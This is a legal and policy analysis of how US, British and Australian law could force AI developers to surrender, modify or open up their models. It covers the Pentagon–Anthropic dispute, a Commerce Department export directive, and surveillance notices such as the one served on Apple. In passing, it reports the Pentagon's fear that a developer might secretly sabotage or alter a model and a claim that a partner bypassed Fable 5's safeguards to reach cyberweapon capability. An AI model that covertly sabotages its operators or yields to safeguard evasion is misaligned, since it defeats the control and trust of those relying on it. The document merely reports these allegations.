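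## Can the US government demand the model itself?

No US law explicitly allows the government to take an AI model from its developer. Surveillance laws deal with communications, so officials who want a model have to turn to laws on defence production, exports, criminal evidence or property. They might want a copy of the weights, use of the model on their own terms, or a version the developer has changed for them. A law that supports one of these demands may not support the others.

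### The Defense Production Act

In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic. The Act dates from the Korean War and lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives its expiry date as September 30, 2026, but a draft stopgap funding law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension. The president signed the stopgap in early September and it runs to December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act is therefore probably still in force.

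Title I of the Act lets the president give companies orders. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, distinguishes two powers under this title. One is the priority order, which requires a company to supply the government before other customers with something it already sells. An AI developer would provide the government with the same model as everyone else, but would serve it first when computing capacity is short. The government regularly uses priority orders for defence purchases, including software, and they were not at issue in the Anthropic dispute.

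The other power is much broader. The president can make a company accept an unwanted contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way in the Korean War, and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented that the government has barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so few courts have had to rule on its limits.

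The answer depends largely on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. Suppose the Pentagon wants Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use. The government could argue that the weights are the same and only the terms of sale have changed. Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of what it sells, and that no customer gets Claude without them. A Commerce Department regulation lets a company reject an order if it is for "an item not supplied" or if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms, but the department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language on allocation slightly favours the government.

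A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The Act also expressly lets the president compel companies, which would give the government a firmer basis than the FBI had against Apple under the All Writs Act. Like Apple, Anthropic could argue that the order would compel speech, in its case because training decisions are editorial choices.

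The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read the Act more broadly than Rozenshtein does. Baker notes that both think the government can force a company to accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily make. If they are right, it matters much less whether a retrained model is a new product. But Baker thinks such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and recent case law probably supports his view. When the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, it relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical of claims to vast powers based on ambiguous wording.

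The law firm Jones Walker instead describes the threat against Anthropic as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture, which would put it among the harder demands to justify. The court record fits Rozenshtein's narrower description better, since Hegseth spoke of compelling Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. But the two demands can overlap in practice. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts. A customer with unlimited contractual rights would get the same refusals until the developer supplied a different model.

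The same test would probably apply to a demand for the weights. A developer that sells only online access could argue that it has never supplied weights to anyone. Anthropic would find this harder to argue, because it already provides Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, to the Pentagon or its main contractors to run on their own systems.

Title VII of the Act lets the government gather information, and it is the only part that a president is publicly known to have used on AI developers. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under it that made them report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. They had to give information about their weights, not copies of them. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes the reporting as it was starting. President Trump later rescinded the order. Title VII also allows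 inspections of a company's records and property, but only as needed to administer or enforce the Act, so it would be a strained basis for taking a working copy of a model.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts, which neither side disputed.

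Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

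They met on February 24, 2026. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. He said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. Hegseth said he was having the company labelled a risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. By then, Lawfare wrote, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the administration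 has invoked the Act to make any AI developer supply or change a model. It has used the Act for other industries, including fuel production in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

Critics, including Rozenshtein, point out that the government threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. These positions are hard, but not impossible, to reconcile, since a buyer can think a product excellent and still not trust the seller. The Pentagon wrote in its justification that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

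That fear turned out to be unfounded for models already in use. The evidence, which the government did not rebut, showed that once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The company also had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions there. So the Pentagon already had a working model, and wanted Anthropic's permission to use it for anything lawful, plus a supply of newer versions. By the summer its lawyers were instead arguing that the real danger was that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

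### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two statutes that had to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 while the case continued, and on August 27 she ruled them unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the label did not meet the terms of its statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. But Lin emphasised that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

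The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the label while they considered the case. In an order quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI models, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might be enough to justify the label.

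The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it on defence work, even though Lin struck down the parallel label.

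Commentators are divided too. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the Washington judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress's own words show what threats it had in mind. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

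Neither court had to decide whether the government could have made Anthropic hand over or change Claude, but the outcome affects how freely a developer can refuse. Lin accepted evidence that the government's actions, if reinstated, would cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company facing a loss that large might give in without an order under the Defense Production Act.

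### The export-control directive of June 2026

A June 12 letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. The letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technology as well as goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement at once by sending a company an "is informed" letter, as it had done before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

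How well the regulations fit depends on what the department was controlling:

- Weights fit best, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration briefly put them on the control list. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so a rule about weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff.
- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they gave a user what he needed to build a cyberweapon.
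- Use of the model over the internet is the weakest fit. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to foreign remote access.

The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

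A developer has few ways to contest such a letter. Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary review that let Lin set aside the supply-chain label as arbitrary. A company can still bring a constitutional claim. In the 1990s encryption disputes, some courts accepted that the First Amendment protects people who publish source code. Their reasoning would help a developer that wants to publish its weights more than one that sells access to a model.

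The letter did not give the government a copy of either model or any right to use one. But the government gained leverage by showing that it could halt a product's sales within hours. Five weeks later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, Conner was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

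### Taking the weights as evidence

A regulator's power to subpoena internal documents could in principle extend to weights. If the FTC suspected a developer of lying about a model's safety, it could argue that it needed the model to check the developer's claims. The Fourth Amendment requires such a demand to be reasonable. The developer could offer supervised testing on its own computers, and a judge would probably ask why the agency needed more. No regulator is publicly known to have made such a demand.

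A search warrant is more forceful because agents can copy the files themselves, even if the company is not a suspect. They would need probable cause to believe that the weights were evidence of a crime, or were stolen or used to commit one. Suppose an engineer stole the weights of a former employer's model and took them to a new employer. The FBI could get a warrant to copy the weights from the new employer's servers and compare them with the original. Prosecutors could then show the results to a jury. The warrant would not authorise the NSA to run the model for its own work.

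Forfeiture can go further and make the government the owner of property used in a crime or gained from one. In principle, it might apply to a model built on stolen weights. But the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines limits forfeiture, so a court might well refuse to take a model worth billions of dollars over a minor offence.

### Emergency powers and invention secrecy

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions during a national emergency that comes at least partly from abroad. It covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An aggressive government lawyer might argue that a developer's foreign investors have such an interest in its weights. Even then, blocking the weights would only stop people from dealing in them. The Act allows confiscation only after an attack on the United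 States or during armed hostilities, and only of property belonging to the foreigners involved.

The 2026 tariff ruling makes it riskier for the government to interpret this law creatively. The Fifth Amendment would also apply. Lin held that officials had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before excluding it from federal work, and a developer could argue that officials must do at least as much before freezing its main product.

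A second emergency law, the Communications Act of 1934, is closer to seizure. It lets a president who proclaims a war or a threat of war take control of facilities for wire communication, with compensation to the owners. Congress was thinking of telephone exchanges and telegraph offices. A president could claim that a data centre also qualifies, but no court has publicly ruled on that. Control of a building and its network is also not the same as a right to copy the models inside.

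The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is less useful for obtaining a model. If disclosing an invention in a patent application could harm national security, the government can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order might stop a developer from publishing a new training method, but it would not give the government the weights. Developers can largely avoid the law by not applying for patents, and many already choose not to apply in order to protect their secrets. An inventor under such an order can claim compensation, and could argue that a ban on publishing violates the First Amendment.

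### Could the government seize the weights and pay for them?

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as private property under the amendment. Model weights are valuable largely because the developer keeps them secret, so they would probably qualify as trade secrets.

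The Constitution would therefore not stop Congress from authorising a forced purchase. The present obstacle is that the president needs a statute. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* that he had no authority to do it. Anthropic cited that case against Trump's order to federal agencies. Lin rejected the argument because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority over what agencies buy, but that does not mean he could take the company's property.

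The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 that is still in force lets the president order "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses, for fair compensation. The section applies only to goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for military or nuclear use. A general-purpose chatbot does not qualify, though the government might try to use the section on a model made solely for the armed forces. It is not publicly known to have tried this with any software.

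If an agency already had a copy of the weights, it would be harder to stop the agency from using them. Federal law lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission, and the owner can sue only for money. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a computer produces them during training. A developer's best claim might be that the government had taken a trade secret.

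Compensation would be hard to set because courts usually award market value, and developers rarely sell their best weights outright. If one agency kept a secret copy for its own use, the developer could go on selling the model, and a court might award something like a licence fee. If the copy leaked, the loss could be close to the model's full value. In *Monsanto*, the court found no taking where the company had submitted data knowing that the law allowed the government to use or disclose it, so a developer that volunteers its weights under loose terms might later have no claim.

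### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress is considering a bill to rewrite the Defense Production Act, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Davidson offered a version of the bill as an addition to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His version keeps "priorities and allocations" as the Act's first title, so the power that Hegseth threatened to use would probably survive in some form.

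Three other proposals would regulate the most advanced models directly. None was law as of December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If passed, it would write into statute the power that the administration exercised by letter in June and make its use routine.

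The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would reach furthest into the companies by placing government evaluators inside them. It would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. Evaluators who work on the developer's machines can test an unreleased model without the government holding a copy. But they would also see much of how the company works, and it would matter a lot what they could report to other agencies.

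The Fourth Amendment would limit how Congress could arrange this. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The court allows surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales. AI development is not yet one of them, so a developer could demand some outside review before it had to open its systems. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

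## What can Britain secretly order a company to build?

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a British minister order a company to build or keep a way to access its users' data. US courts have not settled whether they can make a company write surveillance software. The best-known British order went to Apple and concerned encrypted backups. No AI developer is publicly known to have received one, but the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover most companies that offer a chatbot in Britain.

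### How a technical capability notice works

A technical capability notice makes sure that a company can help when a separate warrant or other authorisation arrives. It does not itself authorise surveillance. The police still need legal authority to get a suspect's stored files from a company under a notice, but the notice means that the company can produce them quickly and in readable form.

The rules are in the part of the Act called *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, and the government's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) explains how officials apply them. The process has four steps:

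1. The Home Secretary consults the company. Officials usually start talking to it long before this, and the consultation must cover the design of whatever the company would build.
2. She decides whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. She must consider its benefits, the number of users, the cost, the technical feasibility and any other effect on the company.
3. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, reviews her decision. He asks whether her conclusions were lawful and reasonable, and does not make the decision afresh. If he refuses, she can try the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body and whose refusal is final.
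4. The company receives the notice and must comply within the time it sets. The notice expires after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds to it, which again needs a judge's approval.

The Home Secretary can impose only the kinds of obligation that Parliament has approved in regulations. One of these is to remove "electronic protection" that the company, or a contractor acting for it, has applied to data, so a notice cannot make a cloud company break encryption that a customer applied to a file before uploading it. The code also says that a notice requires a company to keep the ability to remove its own encryption, not to actually remove it. This is a small demand if the company already holds the keys, but if only the users hold them, the company has to redesign the product or withdraw it.

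Companies with fewer than 10,000 users are exempt from notices about interception or hacking, though they may still have to obey a warrant. The government expects to serve notices on companies that regularly handle warrants and similar demands. It must pay part of the cost of complying with a notice.

The company and its staff may not reveal that a notice exists without the Home Secretary's permission. The company needs no permission to tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office, but the code lists lawyers among the people it might get permission to tell. An American company can show a national security letter to its lawyer without asking. If a company breaks the secrecy rule or ignores the notice, the government can ask a civil court for an injunction.

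### Product changes and the review freeze

Amendments that Parliament passed in 2024 let the Home Secretary give a company a "notification notice", which requires it to tell her before it makes certain changes that would affect its ability to help with surveillance. She can give one to any company that has already assisted with at least one warrant, authorisation or notice, and no judge has to approve it. Companies with fewer than 10,000 users are again exempt.

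The code's example of a reportable change is a company cutting how long it keeps data from six months to seven days. Companies might also have to report extra encryption, but not ordinary security patches. An AI developer under a notification notice might have to report a plan to delete chats sooner. The Home Secretary could not use that notice to block the plan, but she would have time to prepare a technical capability notice.

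The amendments also restrict a company that contests a notice. It can refer the notice back to the Home Secretary, who must consult a Judicial Commissioner on proportionality and the Technical Advisory Board on cost and engineering. During the review, the company does not have to comply with the disputed part, but it must not change the services concerned in a way that would reduce its ability to assist. The review can take up to 180 days, or longer if the company, the Home Secretary and the Judicial Commissioner all agree. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must then approve any decision to confirm or vary the notice.

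An AI company can make several product releases in half a year. If the notice arrived when a developer was about to launch encrypted chats, the developer might have to postpone the launch until the review ended, even if it eventually won.

### National security notices

A national security notice can make a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom take whatever steps the Home Secretary considers necessary for national security, which can include providing "services or facilities" that help an intelligence service work more securely or effectively. The rules on consultation, judicial approval, review and secrecy are the same as for a technical capability notice, but Parliament has not approved a fixed list of what a national security notice can require.

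The code's examples are fairly mundane, such as routing messages a particular way for security or keeping a pool of trusted staff. It also mentions asking a company not to do something it would otherwise do. But the campaign group Privacy International warned in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that the government could use its various notices to make companies send out false security updates.

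The Act partly limits this. The government cannot use a national security notice mainly to do something that requires a warrant, and it must get a warrant for any step that requires one. Hacking a suspect's phone through a fake update would normally need a warrant, so a notice alone should not be enough. But the Act also makes anything a company does under such a notice "lawful for all purposes", which would presumably protect the company if a customer sued.

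### The Apple dispute

Apple's iCloud service stores backups of customers' phones and computers. An optional feature called Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant.

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice demanding access to encrypted iCloud data worldwide, according to press reports. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* reports that Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, approved the notice. *The Washington Post* revealed it on February 7. On February 21 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its optional encryption feature for iCloud, to new users in Britain, and said it had never built a backdoor into its products and never would.

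Apple also sued in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Secretary wanted to keep the whole case secret. After a closed hearing in March, the tribunal ruled on April 7 that the public could know who was suing and that the case concerned technical capability notices. Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, and two individuals brought their own claim against the notice system. In July the tribunal told the government and Apple to agree on "assumed facts", according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. These allowed lawyers to argue in public about a notice even though the government would not admit it existed.

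On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Apple did not restore the feature. On August 29, Computer Weekly reported on a court filing that described access to the communications and metadata of iCloud customers anywhere in the world, which suggested that the notice covered more than the optional encryption feature. The magazine took the filing as confirmation of the notice's scope. But the tribunal had asked for assumed facts, so the filing may only have recorded what both sides agreed to assume for the sake of argument.

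In early September the Home Office issued a second notice, limited to British users' data, according to people briefed on the matter cited in Ars Technica's *UK once again demands backdoor to Apple’s encrypted cloud storage* (2025). The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim in October because of a "change of circumstances". In *The Ticker Tape*, Keenan and Basri (2026) infer that the government had withdrawn and reissued the notice, or substantially changed it, under American pressure.

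Computer Weekly questioned how Apple could tell a British citizen in the United States from an American living in London under the second notice. The campaigners' claim continued, and Apple started a new case in July 2026.

### What the tribunal confirmed

On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary has given Apple a technical capability notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). According to Keenan and Basri, no court had previously confirmed such an order publicly against the government's wishes.

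The government had argued that even admitting the notice existed would damage national security. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) explains that the tribunal normally has to accept the Home Secretary's judgement on such matters unless it is irrational or legally flawed. In this case her evidence was weak. She said that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice, yet *The Times* had attributed its confirmation of the notice to Home Office sources. She said an investigation had found no government source for the leaks, but gave no details of it. She also produced no assessment of whether the tribunal's disclosures in April 2025 had done harm.

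Two American legislators, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson, had also written to the tribunal. They said Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the vice president and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The judges remarked that by the time of the ruling, "anyone with even a passing interest" knew about the notice (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

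The judges did not publish the contents of the notice in their ruling, so the evidence for the January date, the worldwide scope and the narrower version of September 2025 still comes mainly from press reports, plus the disputed filing. The judges also did not decide whether the notice is lawful. They expect a trial of both claims in the first half of 2027 and will hear part of it in private.

An AI developer could not count on the same result. The tribunal ruled against secrecy after almost two years of leaks and public statements by American officials. If nobody leaked a developer's notice, the government would have a much better case for keeping it secret.

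### The argument over mandated backdoors

After the ruling, a government spokesperson defended the notice in a statement quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The spokesperson said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or post, and that the online world should be no different. According to the statement, the government never has direct access to a company's systems, and Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years. The notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so", the spokesperson said, adding that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety.

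The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British group of technologists and scholars, set out the engineers' case in an explainer on the original notice. It distinguishes three kinds of backdoor: a master key held by the government, a mathematical weakness hidden in the encryption, and a company's own ability to unlock the data. Apple's notice appears to demand the third kind. With good end-to-end encryption, an attacker has to break the encryption or break into a user's device. If the company can unlock the data, an attacker can instead threaten or blackmail an employee, and any other government with power over the company can send it a legal order for the data.

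The spokesperson's comparison with a house search is incomplete, because a search warrant does not require every householder to leave a key with the builder. But the government is right that the demand is less novel than the word "backdoor" suggests, because customers who never turned on the optional feature already relied on Apple to guard their encryption keys. Liberty (2026) cites an estimate of about 40 million iCloud users in Britain, which includes people who did not want the extra protection.

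FIPR also says that a notice permits "bulk access" to users' data. That goes too far if it means that the police can browse at will, because they need a separate authorisation before they can read anything. The engineers' argument is stronger when it concerns thieves and foreign states, who would not seek authorisation before exploiting the capability. The capability puts every user at risk, however rarely the British police use it.

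As an alternative, FIPR proposes hacking individual suspects' devices. It cites Operation Venetic, in which British police used data that French and Dutch investigators obtained by hacking EncroChat, an encrypted phone network. Hacking individual devices avoids weakening a service for everyone, but it can be slow and expensive, and it gives the police a reason to leave the flaws they use unfixed.

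Limiting a notice to British users reduces the number of people whose data is exposed, but not necessarily the security risk. EFF argues that breaking end-to-end encryption for one country breaks it for everyone. That is true if Apple has to add a way of unlocking protected accounts to software it uses worldwide. The argument is less convincing if Apple only switches the optional feature off in Britain, since encryption elsewhere stays the same.

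### What a British developer would lack

Apple's most important advantage over a developer based in Britain was the support of the US government. No foreign government is likely to intervene for a London start-up. In July 2025 an official in Britain's technology department told the *Financial Times* that the demand on Apple was annoying the American vice president and that the Home Office would "basically" have to back down.

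Apple could also withdraw a feature from one market and keep offering it elsewhere. Martin thinks this may have been enough to comply with the notice in effect. It would not have satisfied a worldwide notice, since the feature stayed available in other countries. It may fall short even for Britain, because customers who turned the feature on before February 2025 apparently still have it. A British company could also withdraw a product at home, but if the notice covered users abroad, the British courts could still reach its staff, servers and directors.

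The Act is more lenient toward foreign companies. The government can give a technical capability notice to a company anywhere in the world that has a sufficient connection to Britain. But it can sue a company outside the country only over notices that concern interception or communications data (roughly, non-content data). It can enforce a notice about helping the state hack equipment only against someone in the UK. National security notices apply only to operators in the UK. Officials must also consider whether complying would break the law of a foreign company's own country, an objection that a purely British developer could rarely raise about its work at home.

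Google DeepMind is a special case because it is based in Britain but has an American parent. If it received a notice, its parent might ask the US government for help, as Apple apparently did. But DeepMind would first need the Home Secretary's permission to tell its parent about the notice.

### Is an AI service a "telecommunications operator"?

Britain can serve these notices only on postal and telecommunications operators, though it can also serve technical capability notices on companies that plan to become operators. A telecommunications operator is anyone who offers a "telecommunications service" to people in the United Kingdom, or who controls a telecommunication system with a sufficient link to the country. Such services include helping people create, manage or store communications that travel over a network.

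A hosted chatbot seems to qualify, because users send it prompts over the internet and the developer usually stores them with the answers. The British Act's definition of a communication includes signals "between a person and a thing", which leaves a developer little room to argue that a message to a machine is not a communication. A developer might still try that argument in the United States.

The developer's best counterargument is that it sells answers and that transmitting them is incidental, since the code counts websites and apps "only insofar as" they provide a telecommunications service. But the same code treats a car-hire company as providing such a service through its online booking form, so the government evidently reads the definition very broadly. No court has publicly applied the definition to an AI developer, and the government has not said whether it would.

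A notice might not change much for an ordinary chatbot, since the developer can already read its users' chats. The Home Office might ask for faster delivery, or for messages as the user types them. A notice would matter more to a developer that planned to encrypt chats so that it could not read them. A different order, a data retention notice, can make a company keep communications data for up to 12 months, but it does not cover what users write.

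### Could a notice reach model weights?

A developer that only trains models and licenses the weights to others might still be an operator, because the Act covers anyone who controls a telecommunication system. Such a system can be a private network connected to a public one, like a company's London office network. But the developer would hold no customers' chats, so a technical capability notice would give the state little to collect.

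The government could try to get model weights through an equipment interference warrant, which authorises hacking. The warrant can cover "communications, equipment data and other information", and equipment includes computers and storage devices, so it might reach a developer's servers and the files on them. In theory, the Home Secretary could then use a technical capability notice to require the developer to be able to help. This would be an awkward use of the power, because the developer would be helping with a warrant aimed at itself. The government would also have little need for a permanent capability if it wanted to copy a file only once.

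A national security notice is better suited to obtaining model weights. Suppose GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wanted to run a London developer's best model on its own computers. The Home Secretary could argue that a copy of the model was a "facility" that would help GCHQ work more effectively, and that the agency needed it in-house for security. The developer would be handing over its own files rather than somebody's messages, so the rule against using such a notice in place of a warrant might not protect it. This wording gives the British government a more direct argument for obtaining weights than FISA does.

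The developer would still have substantial objections. Parliament wrote the power for telecommunications operators, and a court might refuse to read it as permission to take a company's most valuable asset. The notice must also be proportionate, which is hard to show if GCHQ could use the model through a secure service that the developer runs. Human rights law protects a company's property, and the Act promises only a contribution to the cost of complying, not the market value of what the company gives up. No such notice is publicly known. If the Home Secretary tried to issue one, a Judicial Commissioner would first consider these questions in secret. The public would probably learn of them only if the developer took the case to the tribunal.

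## What does Australia's assistance-and-access law require?

Australia, like Britain, can use a technical capability notice to make a company build something new, but the law bans any demand that would create a "systemic weakness". Australian agencies nearly always ask for voluntary help instead. Parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act in December 2018, and its main powers are now in Part 15 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997*. No AI developer is publicly known to have received a request or notice under these powers.

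### From request to order

Part 15 has three instruments. As with British notices, agencies still need a warrant or similar authorisation to get a suspect's chats.

A **technical assistance request** is voluntary for the company that receives it. The heads of Australia's domestic security service (ASIO), foreign intelligence service (ASIS) and signals intelligence agency (ASD) can make one, as can the heads of police forces, crime commissions and anti-corruption bodies. They need no outside approval, but must tell the company that it can refuse. They can ask the company to develop a new capability. The request lapses after 90 days unless it specifies another expiry date.

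A **technical assistance notice** is compulsory, but covers only help the company can already give. For example, it could require a developer to decrypt stored chats if the developer holds the key. ASIO and the law-enforcement bodies can issue one, but ASIS and ASD cannot. State agencies need the federal police commissioner's approval. The issuer must consult the company first unless the matter is urgent, and can extend the notice beyond 12 months only if the company agrees.

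A **technical capability notice** can require the company to develop new abilities. The process has four steps:

1. ASIO or a law-enforcement body asks the Attorney-General for a notice.
2. The Attorney-General sends the company the proposal and normally gives it at least 28 days to respond.
3. The company can demand an assessment by a former judge and a technical expert. They must give the greatest weight to whether the notice would create a systemic weakness.
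4. The Attorney-General considers their report, but does not have to follow it. The Communications Minister must then approve the notice.

Unlike in Britain, no serving judge or independent commissioner has to approve the notice. But an Australian notice cannot make a company build a way to remove its own encryption, which Britain apparently demanded of Apple. A company can challenge a compulsory notice in court, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026).

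### Tests, secrecy and penalties

Whoever issues a request or notice must be satisfied that it is reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. They must consider whether other methods would work and which would intrude least on people who are not under investigation. Law-enforcement bodies can use the powers only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. ASIO can use them to protect national security.

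Anyone at the company who reveals a request or notice without authority faces up to five years in prison. The company can consult a lawyer without permission and complain to the official watchdogs. It can also publish the exact number of requests and notices of each type it received over a period of at least six months, but it may not say which agencies sent them. American companies, by contrast, can report national security demands only in ranges.

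A company that defies a compulsory notice can be fined up to 47,619 penalty units, which was almost A$10 million at the 2018 rate and is more now. The maximum for an individual is 238 units, or about A$50,000 at the 2018 rate. Recipients have to comply only as far as they are able. Companies that comply with any of the three instruments are immune from civil lawsuits for doing so, and the government normally covers the reasonable cost of complying with a notice.

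### Is an AI developer a "designated communications provider"?

Australia's assistance-and-access law almost certainly covers companies that offer AI chatbots. It applies to anyone who provides an "electronic service" with at least one user in Australia, meaning a service that lets people access material over a network. "Material" includes text and data in any form, so a chatbot fits easily, whether or not a message to a machine counts as a communication. Unlike Britain, Australia has no exemption for small companies.

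Other categories cover companies that develop software for such a service, or software that someone could install on a computer connected to an Australian network. A developer that only publishes models for download might therefore qualify. A cloud host would also qualify, because it provides a service that helps the chatbot run.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be covered even though Australia is only a host state for them. They would have a defence if a notice required them to do something in the United States that broke American law. A developer in Sydney could not use that defence for work it did in Australia.

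### Testing the ban on systemic weaknesses

The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that "affects a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness "selectively introduced" to technology connected with a particular person, even if the agency does not know who that person is. The ban on systemic weaknesses covers voluntary requests as well as notices. It also forbids agencies to stop a company from fixing such a weakness.

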